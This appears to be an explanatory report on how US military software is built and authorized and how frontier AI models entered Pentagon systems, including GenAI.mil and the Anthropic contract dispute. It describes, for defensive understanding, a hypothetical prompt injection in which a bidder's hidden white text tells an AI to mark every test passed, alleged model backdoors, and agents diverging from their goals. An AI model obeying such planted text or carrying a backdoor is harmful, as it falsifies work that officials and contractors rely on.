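# AI models in US military software development and command systems

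## How military software is built, approved and run

Between 2024 and 2026, the US military added commercial AI models to the tools its people use to write software, handle paperwork, analyse intelligence and choose targets. The models come from frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI that train the most capable general-purpose systems. Their customer is the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has also been called the Department of War since an executive order in September 2025.

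How much harm a faulty or hijacked model could do depends largely on which files it can read, what code it can change, and which systems later run that code. That is hard to judge without knowing how ordinary military software gets from a programmer to a headquarters or an aircraft, and who handles it on the way. Nearly all the evidence is American, because the Pentagon, its testers, Congress's auditors and the US courts publish a fair amount on the subject, while other armed forces publish much less.

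### From a developer's editor to a command post

The Air Force directs its aircraft from 21 Air Operations Centers, which it treats as weapon systems, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kessel Run Launches Program for ‘Next-Gen’ Air Operations Center*. Hundreds or even thousands of airmen use the software in these centers to identify targets and write the orders that assign aircraft to missions. An Air Force unit called Kessel Run develops a growing part of that software, a suite called KRADOS. It combines separate programs for refueling, fighter and bomber movements, and targeting options into one display that looks like a website. The center in Qatar was the first to plan and run its daily air orders without the old system, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Air Force Unit Replaces Legacy IT with Kessel Run’s New Software*.

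Suppose KRADOS shows the wrong amount of fuel left in a tanker aircraft, and a developer sets out to fix it. (The bug is fictitious. The stages are the usual ones for this kind of work, though each program sets its own permissions.)

The developer first changes a few lines in an editor on her own machine. She, the machine's administrators and any add-on in the editor can alter the text at this stage. One such add-on is a coding assistant, a model that suggests or writes code. The change then goes to the repository, a shared store that keeps every version of the code and records which account made each change. A colleague reads the new lines, and someone with permission merges them into the main version. Anyone with write access can propose a change, and the repository's administrators can also switch off the rule that requires a second reader.

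The next step is the build, in which a server takes the source code, fetches the outside libraries the program depends on, and turns them into a package that a computer can run. People seldom watch this happen. *Software Acquisition* (2023), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, describes the Pentagon's pipelines and lists tools that automate development "with minimal human intervention". Anyone who controls the build server or its scripts can change the product, as can the maintainers of any library the server fetches. The colleague who approved the fuel fix read the source code but not the package built from it.

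Automated tests then check that the fuel figure is correct and that the package has no known security flaws. Anyone who can edit the tests can let a bad change through without editing the code itself.

Before software can run on a military network, a senior official must grant an authorization to operate (ATO), a formal decision that the system's security risk is acceptable. The official does not edit the code and normally judges it from scan results and documents rather than reading it line by line. Some programs hold a continuous authorization, under which the official approves the pipeline and its monitoring, and releases that pass the pipeline's checks go out without a new signature. The official is then relying on the pipeline and on the people and software that can alter it.

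Last, a release account sends the package to the servers that support the command post, where local administrators decide which version runs and with what settings. Weapon software follows much the same route, but the final laboratory and field trials take longer before technicians load it onto the aircraft or missile. Commercial software is supposed to follow the route too. A Pentagon official stressed in GovCIO Media & Research's *DOD Expands DevSecOps to Accelerate Software Deployment* that it needs the same automated handling, above all when patches arrive.

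As of fiscal year 2024, outsiders did not have a good picture of who could access KRADOS along this route. *Air Operations Center*, by the Pentagon's independent weapons tester, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), records that the Air Force was releasing the upgrades that include KRADOS in increments, with no dedicated operational test of any of them. The Air Force did not test the software supply chain that year, and it had not given DOT&E enough data on critical parts of that chain or on the unclassified environments where developers work. Testers visited one center that had the new software, but operational constraints and decisions about system administration kept them from probing it. As a result, the office responsible for finding out whether anyone had tampered with KRADOS could say little about the earliest stages of the route, which it had recommended assessing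 in each of the two previous years. These gaps are not themselves evidence of tampering.

In its fiscal 2025 report, DOT&E proposed that testers also use contractors' own tests, early releases and the documents supporting security authorizations. It warned that this would take "an unprecedented level of collaboration" with the services and agencies.

### Software factories and contractors

Kessel Run is a software factory, a military unit with a shared set of tools for writing, testing and releasing software continuously. The services had about 30 software factories in 2022, all under the Pentagon's operational control and most funded by their own service (FedTech, 2022). One of the best known, the Air Force's Platform One, then had about 220 airmen, civil servants and contractors, whom the Air Force had drawn from Kessel Run and several sister units. Platform One mostly supplies tools that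 other teams build on, so a fault there could spread further than a fault in any single application.

The Army Software Factory in Austin, Texas, works on a smaller scale and trains its own programmers. Fath (2026), in *Army & ACC*, describes a sergeant who had operated a radar that locates enemy artillery and arrived with little technical experience. The sergeant now writes applications for fires and targeting. Another of the factory's products replaced radio calls and spreadsheets with a live picture of each unit's ammunition, water and equipment. Several Army divisions use it, according to Fath (2026), in *Infantry officer finds new mission at Army Software Factory*.

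Traditionally, the Pentagon wrote down its requirements for weapon software, a contractor built to them, and the finished software arrived in one delivery at the end, an approach known as "waterfall". Users had no continuous say, and changes could add expense and delay. The factories instead work in short cycles, an approach that GAO says delivers software at intervals of a few days to 90 days. By contrast, major weapon programs take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). That figure covers whole weapons, including hardware, so it does not measure how fast contractors write code, but software that ships with the hardware has to follow the hardware's schedule.

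Ownership of the code differs too. A software factory holds its own repository and can change the code the same day. The Cipher Brief notes disputes going back to 2017 over Lockheed Martin's claims to parts of the software for the F-35 fighter, which it makes. Where a company owns the code, or is the only one able to build it, the government may need that company for every change.

Kessel Run, an Air Force software factory, shares work on the Air Operations Centers with contractors. DOT&E names RTX and Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) as the major ones, and SAIC holds a $374 million contract to sustain and modernize the centers until the summer of 2027. Kessel Run wants the next contract to bring in AI, and Air & Space Forces Magazine gives June 2027 as the target for the award. About 30 of Kessel Run's own people also spent two days in June 2026 learning to build applications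 from scratch with AI, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Kessel Run goes hands on with AI to speed software delivery*. GAO finds that weapon programs are using modern software methods more than before.

How long a software tool lasts depends partly on how it is funded. A pilot project can end when its funds run out, even if it is popular. A program of record is an approved acquisition program with its own line in the defense budget, managers, and commanders who plan around it. The upgrades that include KRADOS began in 2017 as an experiment with the Pentagon's innovation unit. They became six rapid acquisition programs in 2019, and in October 2021 the Air Force merged them with the older Air Operations Center system into a single software program. By then, removing the software would have been much harder than not renewing an experiment.

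### Impact Levels and separate networks

The Pentagon assigns cloud systems Impact Levels (ILs) based on the sensitivity of the data they may hold. IL4 and IL5 cover controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which the government still restricts, and IL5 is the stricter of the two. IL6 is for secret data. IL7 is the Pentagon's label for environments that handle top secret and other highly sensitive material, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*.

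An impact level describes an environment. A product needs separate authorization to run there, even if its vendor has signed a contract. When eight technology companies agreed in 2026 to supply AI for IL6 and IL7, DefenseScoop could not establish whether all of them already had authorization to deploy on the classified networks.

Those networks are physically or cryptographically separate from the public internet. According to the fiscal 2020 edition of DOT&E's *Air Operations Center*, the Air Operations Center software runs, when required, on SIPRNET, which carries secret traffic; the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, which carries top secret traffic; and networks that the United States shares with its allies. Somebody has to move each software update onto SIPRNET across a controlled gateway, because a software company cannot send it there directly over the internet.

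Separating classified from unclassified systems is better at stopping secrets from leaking out than at stopping flawed code from coming in. The KRADOS upgrades depend on unclassified development environments, although the finished product serves a classified command post. A flaw introduced on the unclassified side crosses the gateway with the rest of the package unless a test or someone reading the code catches it first.

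### What a model is, and what an agent adds

A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, together with ordinary software that does arithmetic with them. The company that trains the model adjusts the weights using an enormous amount of text until the model becomes good at predicting what comes next. Anyone who has the file and suitable computers can run the model. When a user sends a request, the software uses the weights to compute an output, usually text, without changing the weights.

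AI models are updated differently from conventional programs, which receive patches. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in a case that Anthropic brought against the Pentagon, treats it as undisputed that the company's Claude models are static once the Pentagon has them running. They do not change on their own, and improving one means training a new model and replacing the old one entirely. An administrator can still immediately change how the system behaves, without altering the model's weights, by rewriting the standing instructions that accompany each request or by adding a filter or a tool.

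An agent is a model with tools. Suppose the Army's supply-reporting software counts a battalion's water twice, and a soldier describes the problem to a model without tools. The model replies with a likely cause and six corrected lines of code. If the answer is wrong, it has no effect on the software unless someone decides to use it.

When the same model has access to the repository, it can write a command such as "open this file", which a surrounding program carries out, sending the contents back in the next request. In this way the model finds the counting function, edits it, runs the tests, reads the failure message, edits again and submits the change. The model still only produces text. The surrounding program turns that text into action through an account, and the account's permissions to read, change, run, send or approve limit what can go wrong. If the account can only propose changes,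 a bad edit has to wait for a person to review it, but if the account can also merge and release changes, the same edit could reach the readiness reports of several divisions before anyone has looked at it.

### Attacker, vendor and model

Security engineers worry most about single points of compromise, meaning any component, account, vendor or release channel that would give an attacker who took it over access to many systems. The build server on KRADOS's route could be one, as could a library that every Platform One customer uses. A model becomes one when many units' tools rely on the same weights or the same vendor's service.

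Trouble at such a point can start with an outside attacker, the vendor or the model itself, and official language tends not to distinguish between them. The statute on military supply chains concerns "the risk that an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert a national security system. Congress wrote it in 2010 with attacks on the Pentagon's systems in mind. In early 2026 the Pentagon applied it to Anthropic, an American vendor, during a dispute between them over limits on use. The four-page memorandum behind the decision warned that the company might disable or alter its model during an operation, that the model might drift, and that it might contain backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that appear only under conditions chosen by whoever planted them.

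In August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled the designation unlawful. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a way into deployed models, and had not rebutted the company's evidence that it could not access, alter or shut them down. This is strong evidence that Anthropic could not remotely interfere with Claude as the Pentagon then ran it, but it does not cover other vendors' arrangements or what a company might put into a model before delivery. The Pentagon's protection against that second risk is the testing that it and the cloud providers carry out on each new model before approval.

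The model can also cause problems that nobody intended. The court accepted that language models can produce responses that diverge from the goals of the people who trained them, and that the risk grows when they act as agents with little supervision. In a less clear case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used Anthropic's ordinary commercial model in 2025, and it refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic had not tailored the model to the agency's work, and nothing in the record indicates that the agency suspected malice.

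Hard cases can be classified by who intended the harm. A foreign intelligence service that steals a vendor's release account is an outside attacker, even though the damage arrives through the vendor's software. So is someone who hides instructions in a document that a model will read and then follow, a technique called prompt injection. An officer who sees a wrong fuel figure in an Air Operations Center may not be able to tell whether an outside attacker, the vendor or an AI agent's error caused it, but the remedies have little in common. Better passwords don't stop a vendor whose credentials are valid, and a contract with the vendor doesn't bind a foreign spy. Neither measure prevents an agent from misreading its task and editing the wrong file. The practical defenses against that are narrow permissions and a person who reads the change before it ships.

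## The contracts that brought frontier models into the Pentagon, 2024 to 2026

The Pentagon got access to Claude through other companies' products. In November 2024, Anthropic announced that it would offer Claude to US defense and intelligence agencies through a partnership with Amazon, which rents out cloud servers, and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the military. Fortune (2024) reported that month that much of the military's work with generative AI seemed to consist of small projects and tests.

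From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, through its contractors' platforms. The contractors had to accept Anthropic's usage policy, so Anthropic's restrictions also applied to the Pentagon's use. When the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its AI portal for unclassified work, in December 2025, Claude was still the only model from the labs involved that was also used for classified work, according to DefenseScoop. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary who runs Pentagon research and engineering, later called relying on one model a mistake, whichever company supplied it.

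### The awards of July 2025

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts directly with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). A ceiling is the most the government may spend under a contract, and it can spend far less. According to Kundu's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security*, OpenAI was to receive $2 million immediately, one percent of its ceiling.

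Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that OpenAI's largest publicly recorded federal payment came from a $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command, which was active in March 2026. If so, the publicly recorded payments under the separate $200 million award were smaller. Poulson describes the federal procurement database as increasingly unreliable, so the real total could be higher.

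The labs agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", in areas from logistics to intelligence and combat. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws this from more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, which The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. All four agreements also provide for the company and the department to share information with each other, which goes well beyond an ordinary software sale. The prototypes later became the basis for tools on classified networks.

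The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own upcoming models, according to contract passages quoted by the AI Now Institute. The reason given in the contracts is that the labs know what they will release next, while outsiders do not. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that a company reporting on the dangers of its own product has a conflict of interest. Both points can be true, so it matters whether anyone independent checks the forecasts.

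### The "any lawful use" clause

Anthropic's policy for military customers permitted analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks people without a human decision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem in 2025. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and then the July award, while the limits were in force.

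That fall, as the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon changed its position and told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth made this a general policy in his AI strategy memorandum, which ordered officials to write "any lawful use" language into every contract the department uses to buy AI services.

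A customer on ordinary commercial terms has to obey both the law and the vendor's usage policy. The clause removes the vendor's policy, leaving the company no contractual ground to object to a legal use. It doesn't authorize illegal uses, so its effect depends on how much the law forbids. No law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons, as Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Hegseth, and the department regularly buys commercial datasets containing Americans' personal information. Some of what Anthropic refused to allow could therefore be lawful.

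### The two sides' arguments

Michael traded emails and draft contract language with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, from December 4, 2025, to March 4, 2026. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous killing.

Anthropic argued for limits on weapons use because it believed Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. Amodei told Michael that the company based the proposed limits on its knowledge of "how these particular models behave" and was not second-guessing the military's expertise in running operations. On surveillance, the company argued mainly that the law had gaps, because AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that legislators did not have in mind when they wrote the existing rules. It also argued that Claude might collect more information about Americans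 than its user intended.

Better models or convincing tests could answer the argument about weapons but not the legal one, which gets stronger as models become better at piecing together a person's life from scattered records. Anthropic also defended the limits on principle, saying that giving them up would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had created it. Amodei was publicly calling for bright red lines on both subjects while the talks went on.

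The Pentagon argued that a vendor should not decide how the department used its models. Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives on February 24 that their concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over the department. Michael later said in a sworn declaration that, at the December 4 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. That would be unworkable for a commander with only minutes to act.

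Thayer (2026), a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor that can withhold or put conditions on critical technology creates an operational risk, even if it never means to sabotage anything. He does not accuse Anthropic of bad intentions, but he believes decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the public. The institute filed a brief supporting the government.

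That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another vendor. The California court agreed that the department could choose its own vendor, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help move Claude off its systems. The evidence that Anthropic wanted a say in individual operations is weaker. Apart from the usage policy, the court found no sign that the company had tried to restrict operational decisions, and Amodei said publicly that it had never objected to a particular operation. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation. The executive had spoken to a software vendor, and the record does not show what the concern was. Amodei told the department before the break that the company did not object to that use.

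### The break and the designations

At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and the Pentagon's partners. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

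Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. Hegseth then directed the department, in a post, to designate the company a supply chain risk. He also barred anyone doing business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defense.

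The formal determination is dated March 3. On the morning of March 4, before the dispute had reached a court, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about the latest contract draft, "I think we are very close here." The judge found this email hard to reconcile with Michael's March 2 memorandum, which called the risk from Anthropic unacceptable. That spring, officials also discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its model for finding security flaws in software.

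The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. In August, a California court ruled against the designation made under the 2010 supply chain statute, finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and that the contractor ban exceeded the statute. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation, as Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The majority in the 2–1 decision found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that the restrictions on Claude posed a security risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

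Anthropic then asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The company argued that the majority had interpreted a law meant for hostile foreign actors so broadly that it could apply to any government contractor, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, which draws on Reuters reporting.

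Michael told CNBC on November 20 that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk. He said that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and that weapons developers make up much of the Pentagon's supply chain. The California court treated as undisputed a much narrower refusal, which by the end of the talks covered only mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon's case would be considerably stronger if Anthropic's terms did bar ordinary weapons engineering.

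### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI signed an agreement for classified networks on February 27, the day Trump and Hegseth moved against Anthropic. It presented the deal as protecting much the same limits Anthropic had sought. The contract language that OpenAI published forbids "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" existing surveillance laws. It also requires rigorous testing of AI in autonomous weapons under the Pentagon's own directive on those weapons. Both limits rest on rules the government already has to follow, whereas Anthropic demanded limits beyond the law. But the weapons passage cites the directive by its 2023 date, which might hold the Pentagon to that text if it later changes the rules.

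Within days OpenAI announced stronger wording. According to the text OpenAI added, the Pentagon accepted that the contract prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sources. This covers part of the legal gap that worried Anthropic, though the word "deliberate" does not rule out incidental collection. OpenAI went further in July, when it published principles stating that its contracts do not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the statement.

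Outsiders can't check that summary against the whole contract. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) concludes that the deal ultimately permits any use the government considers legal. The outlet, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, obtained a version of the contract that calls for models with "minimal refusal rates". When a model declines a request, the refusal takes effect without any lawyer reading a contract, so training a model to refuse less would remove a practical limit as well as a legal one.

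OpenAI says that it rejected the phrase and that the signed agreement does not contain it. The Intercept had asked only for final documents. A government lawyer first confirmed that this one was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and eventually said that it was not final. A separate paper, signed by both sides on February 6, records OpenAI's agreement to a document with the same version number. The text under the corresponding heading in the February 27 agreement is blacked out. The papers are good evidence that the Pentagon wanted such models, but they don't settle whether OpenAI agreed to supply them.

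### Eight companies for classified networks

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI on its secret (IL6) and most sensitive (IL7) networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The stated purpose is "lawful operational use", though Oracle (2026) wrote only "lawful use" in its own announcement.

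The eight companies offered different products. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle run the cloud computers that models operate on, and Nvidia's agreement centers on its Nemotron models, which customers can inspect and modify (TechSpot, *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*). Reflection, a start-up backed by Nvidia, had not yet released a model. Amazon and Microsoft had worked on classified systems for years, and the Associated Press could not immediately tell whether the new agreements changed much for them (San Mateo Daily Journal, *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI*).

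A Pentagon spokesperson said that some companies with agreements were already on contract while others were finalizing details, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The announcement did not include payments or dates when the models would be available.

OpenAI and xAI won their awards in July 2025, but ChatGPT and Grok joined GenAI.mil more than a year later, on August 31, 2026, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Deployment on classified systems may have sped up. Newer suppliers said the Pentagon had cut the time it takes to bring a product onto secret and top secret systems from 18 months or more to under three months, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*.

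In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). By September ChatGPT and Grok were in use on Maven, Palantir's command and targeting software, and by Michael's own estimate about 90 percent of classified work had already moved off Claude. That figure gives little information about the other companies on the May list.

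### What the Pentagon has not disclosed

In a letter of July 6, Warren wrote that the Pentagon had given Congress no details of the May agreements except that they allow lawful operational use on classified systems. The Pentagon had offered usage figures for GenAI.mil, such as 1.3 million users, as evidence of success, but these figures don't measure safeguards or accuracy.

Warren asked for the full text of all eight agreements by July 20. She also asked whether their terms were identical and whether the Pentagon had offered any of the companies language it had refused Anthropic. If it had, that would badly weaken the Pentagon's claim that it could not accept limits from a vendor. Her other questions covered the use of AI in choosing targets, the checks on information models generate about a target, and any plan to change the directive on autonomous weapons.

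She also asked how the department tests models from different companies against one another for a given task. The answer would matter to users because the Pentagon uses several vendors to avoid relying on one, and that helps only if somebody knows which model can safely replace another.

The contract papers that The Intercept published in September include one agreement for classified networks, OpenAI's, with long passages removed. The Intercept was still waiting for the government to produce the equivalent documents from the other labs.

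## GenAI.mil and the general-purpose assistants

GenAI.mil is a website where the Pentagon's more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors can use commercial AI models for unclassified tasks. They need a common access card, the department's standard smart card, and a computer on its unclassified network, according to Lopez (2025), in *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool*. When the site opened on December 9, 2025, a pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" made staff in at least one Army office wonder whether hackers had sent it, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*.

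For almost nine months, the only model available was Google's Gemini for Government. OpenAI had promised ChatGPT for early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). ChatGPT arrived on August 31, alongside Grok, after months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026) in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. The military version, ChatGPT Mil, started with GPT-5.4 Terra, and a source familiar with OpenAI's work told Vincent that version 5.6 would follow soon.

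The newer assistants let users chat, keep long projects in one place and save instructions for reuse. Lopez suggests in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that people can now get a first, second and third opinion. That helps when one model makes a mistake the others don't share, but if the user gives all three the same outdated document, they may well give the same wrong answer.

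All three assistants are cleared for IL5, so users can enter controlled unclassified information, such as an unreleased contract document. Users may not enter classified material, personally identifiable information or health records, according to *Demystifying GenAI.mil & WDP for Standards Research* (Olness, 2026), a briefing by a program manager in the Pentagon's standards office. IL5 clearance does not ensure that an assistant's answers are correct.

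### Documents, web search and agents

GenAI.mil uses retrieval-augmented generation to answer questions about documents that weren't in a model's training data, such as a memo written last week. When a user uploads a file and asks a question, the software searches the file for relevant passages and adds them to the request before the model answers. The model can still misread a passage or add something that isn't in it, so Olness overstates the case when he tells users that this method restricts the model to the text of their documents. He also advises them to check the citations and search the original by hand.

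Gemini can also draw on Google Search. When it announced the launch, the War Department (2025) claimed that this "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations", or statements that a model makes up. Search supplies facts more recent than the model's training, but also text that people outside the Pentagon wrote and can change. ChatGPT Mil has Offline Search, which gives detailed citations and needs refreshing to include new information.

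In June 2026 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office moved the search functions of GAMECHANGER, a collection of more than 50,000 defense policy documents, onto GenAI.mil (CDAO, 2026). Users can also connect GenAI.mil to the War Data Platform, which holds logistics, finance, personnel and readiness records. The model receives only the records that the user already has permission to see. Olness writes that people are now combining the two systems, although he labels several of his most ambitious examples "visionary".

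Since March 2026, users have also been able to build their own agents with Agent Designer, a Gemini feature. They describe a task in ordinary English and the software sets up the agent, with no programming required, according to *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026), a post by a Google vice president. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* says the agents can carry out tasks with several steps and use several data sources, and that users can share them directly with colleagues. Some of the most popular agents draft staff documents, such as the report a unit writes after an operation.

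By mid-April, users had built more than 103,000 agents, a Pentagon official says in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). Users had logged 1.1 million sessions, each consisting of one person using one agent once. That averages about 11 sessions per agent, so many agents were probably experiments that their makers soon dropped, while a few popular ones may each serve thousands of people. The CDAO counted "hundreds of thousands" of agents by June.

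### A contracting officer builds an agent

OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) lists drafting and reviewing contract papers among the platform's everyday uses. Suppose an Army contracting officer has to compare three companies' bids for laptops that must survive heat, dust, shock and vibration under MIL-STD-810H, a military testing standard. (The purchase is fictitious, but Olness proposes an agent much like this one.)

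She logs in with her card and uploads the Army's request for bids, the standard and the three proposals. If a proposal includes résumés with home addresses, she has to remove them first because of the ban on personal information. Then she opens Agent Designer and describes an agent that lists the tests the Army requires, finds the page where each company reports its results, marks anything missing, and drafts a memo. She shares the finished agent with four colleagues.

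Each time a user runs the agent, the model receives the agent's standing instructions, the user's question, the passages the software retrieved from the files, and the earlier messages in the conversation. If web search is on, it also receives text from websites. In Olness's version, the agent also looks up each bidder's past parts failures on the War Data Platform.

GenAI.mil keeps chat histories, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026), and it must also store a user's agent for her colleagues to use it. OpenAI says that data stays in the government environment and is not used to train its public or commercial models. Neither its announcement nor the Pentagon's launch release gives a retention period for the files. The Air Force disclosed more about an earlier chatbot, NIPRGPT. It encrypted users' workspaces, logged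 and audited every interaction, and warned users that the government could inspect anything they stored, according to the Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025).

If the officer forgets to list the shock test, the agent leaves it out for all three bidders, and her colleagues repeat the omission every time they run the agent. The memo looks complete, so no one might notice the mistake until an engineer compares the memo with the Army's request or a losing bidder complains.

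A bidder could also deliberately falsify the draft memo by hiding white text in its proposal that instructs any AI model to mark every test as passed. If the model follows this prompt injection, the memo will list every test as passed. The officer could catch this by opening the pages the memo cites, which would contain no test results. This agent can't award a contract, so the injection works only if she signs without checking those pages.

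Olness worries more about false connections than about invented text. A model might attribute a company's frequent part failures to the testing standard when a supply chain problem caused them. He therefore wants users to check the underlying records and a colleague to review the analysis before anyone uses it to evaluate a contractor.

A correct answer can still reveal a secret by combining records that are harmless on their own. Garrett Lee, who sells security software for Broadcom, gives an example in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. Someone gives a model maintenance schedules, supply data, readiness data and deployment information, then asks which units will struggle over the next 60 days. The answer is a list of military weaknesses that appears in none of the sources. Checking permissions doesn't prevent this, since the user may be entitled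 to see every record. Olness asks users to take "extreme caution" when they combine datasets, which leaves the judgment to the person asking.

### The chatbots it replaced

The services had their own chatbots before GenAI.mil. The Air Force Research Laboratory released NIPRGPT in June 2024 and named it after NIPRNet, the military's unclassified network. More than 700,000 people across the department had used it by the time it closed. The Army, which had a tool called CamoGPT, blocked NIPRGPT from its networks in April 2025 over cybersecurity and data concerns, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*. Gabriel Chiulli, the Army technology officer who made that decision, said he wanted firm rules before soldiers moved from experiments to real work. A third tool, Ask Sage, could also handle some classified material.

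By early February 2026, all five services under the Pentagon had adopted GenAI.mil as their main AI platform, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. The Coast Guard, which belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, was still developing its own assistant. Officials had warned about paying twice for the same thing, and Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said older systems were being retired partly to simplify. The Navy made GenAI.mil mandatory for its users, while the Army let its people keep using some of its earlier models.

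The Air Force moved fastest, closing NIPRGPT on December 31, 2025, three weeks after GenAI.mil opened. It had planned to retire the chatbot in 2026. Users' files did not transfer automatically and the Air Force provided no export tool, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*, so users had to copy out whatever they needed by hand. Some users complained that the older tools had been more advanced than GenAI.mil, according to SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*.

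### How many people use it

Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said in June 2026 that the department had only 80,000 AI users in December and now had 1.5 million, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*. The December figure is hard to reconcile with the 700,000 people who had tried NIPRGPT. He may have been comparing the number of people active in December with a running total of users, which would overstate the growth.

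Michael also described the 1.5 million as "using AI every day", and some outlets took him literally. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* calls them "daily users". The official counts before and after his remark included anyone who had used the platform even once. In February a Pentagon official gave a figure of 1.1 million "unique users", and later in June the CDAO wrote that over 1.6 million people "have used" the platform.

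The number of prompts also suggests that use fell far short of everyone using the platform daily. By May it had processed more than 57 million prompts from 1.3 million users, according to the Pentagon research office's figures in CDO Magazine. That is about 44 prompts per person in five and a half months, or roughly two a week, though the true rate was somewhat higher because many people joined partway through. The CDAO's June release gives figures for prompts and agents but not uploads. Particle.news' *Google Rolls Out Gemini AI Agents Across Pentagon Workforce* puts uploaded documents at more than four million, but the site is a news aggregator and a weak source for such a number.

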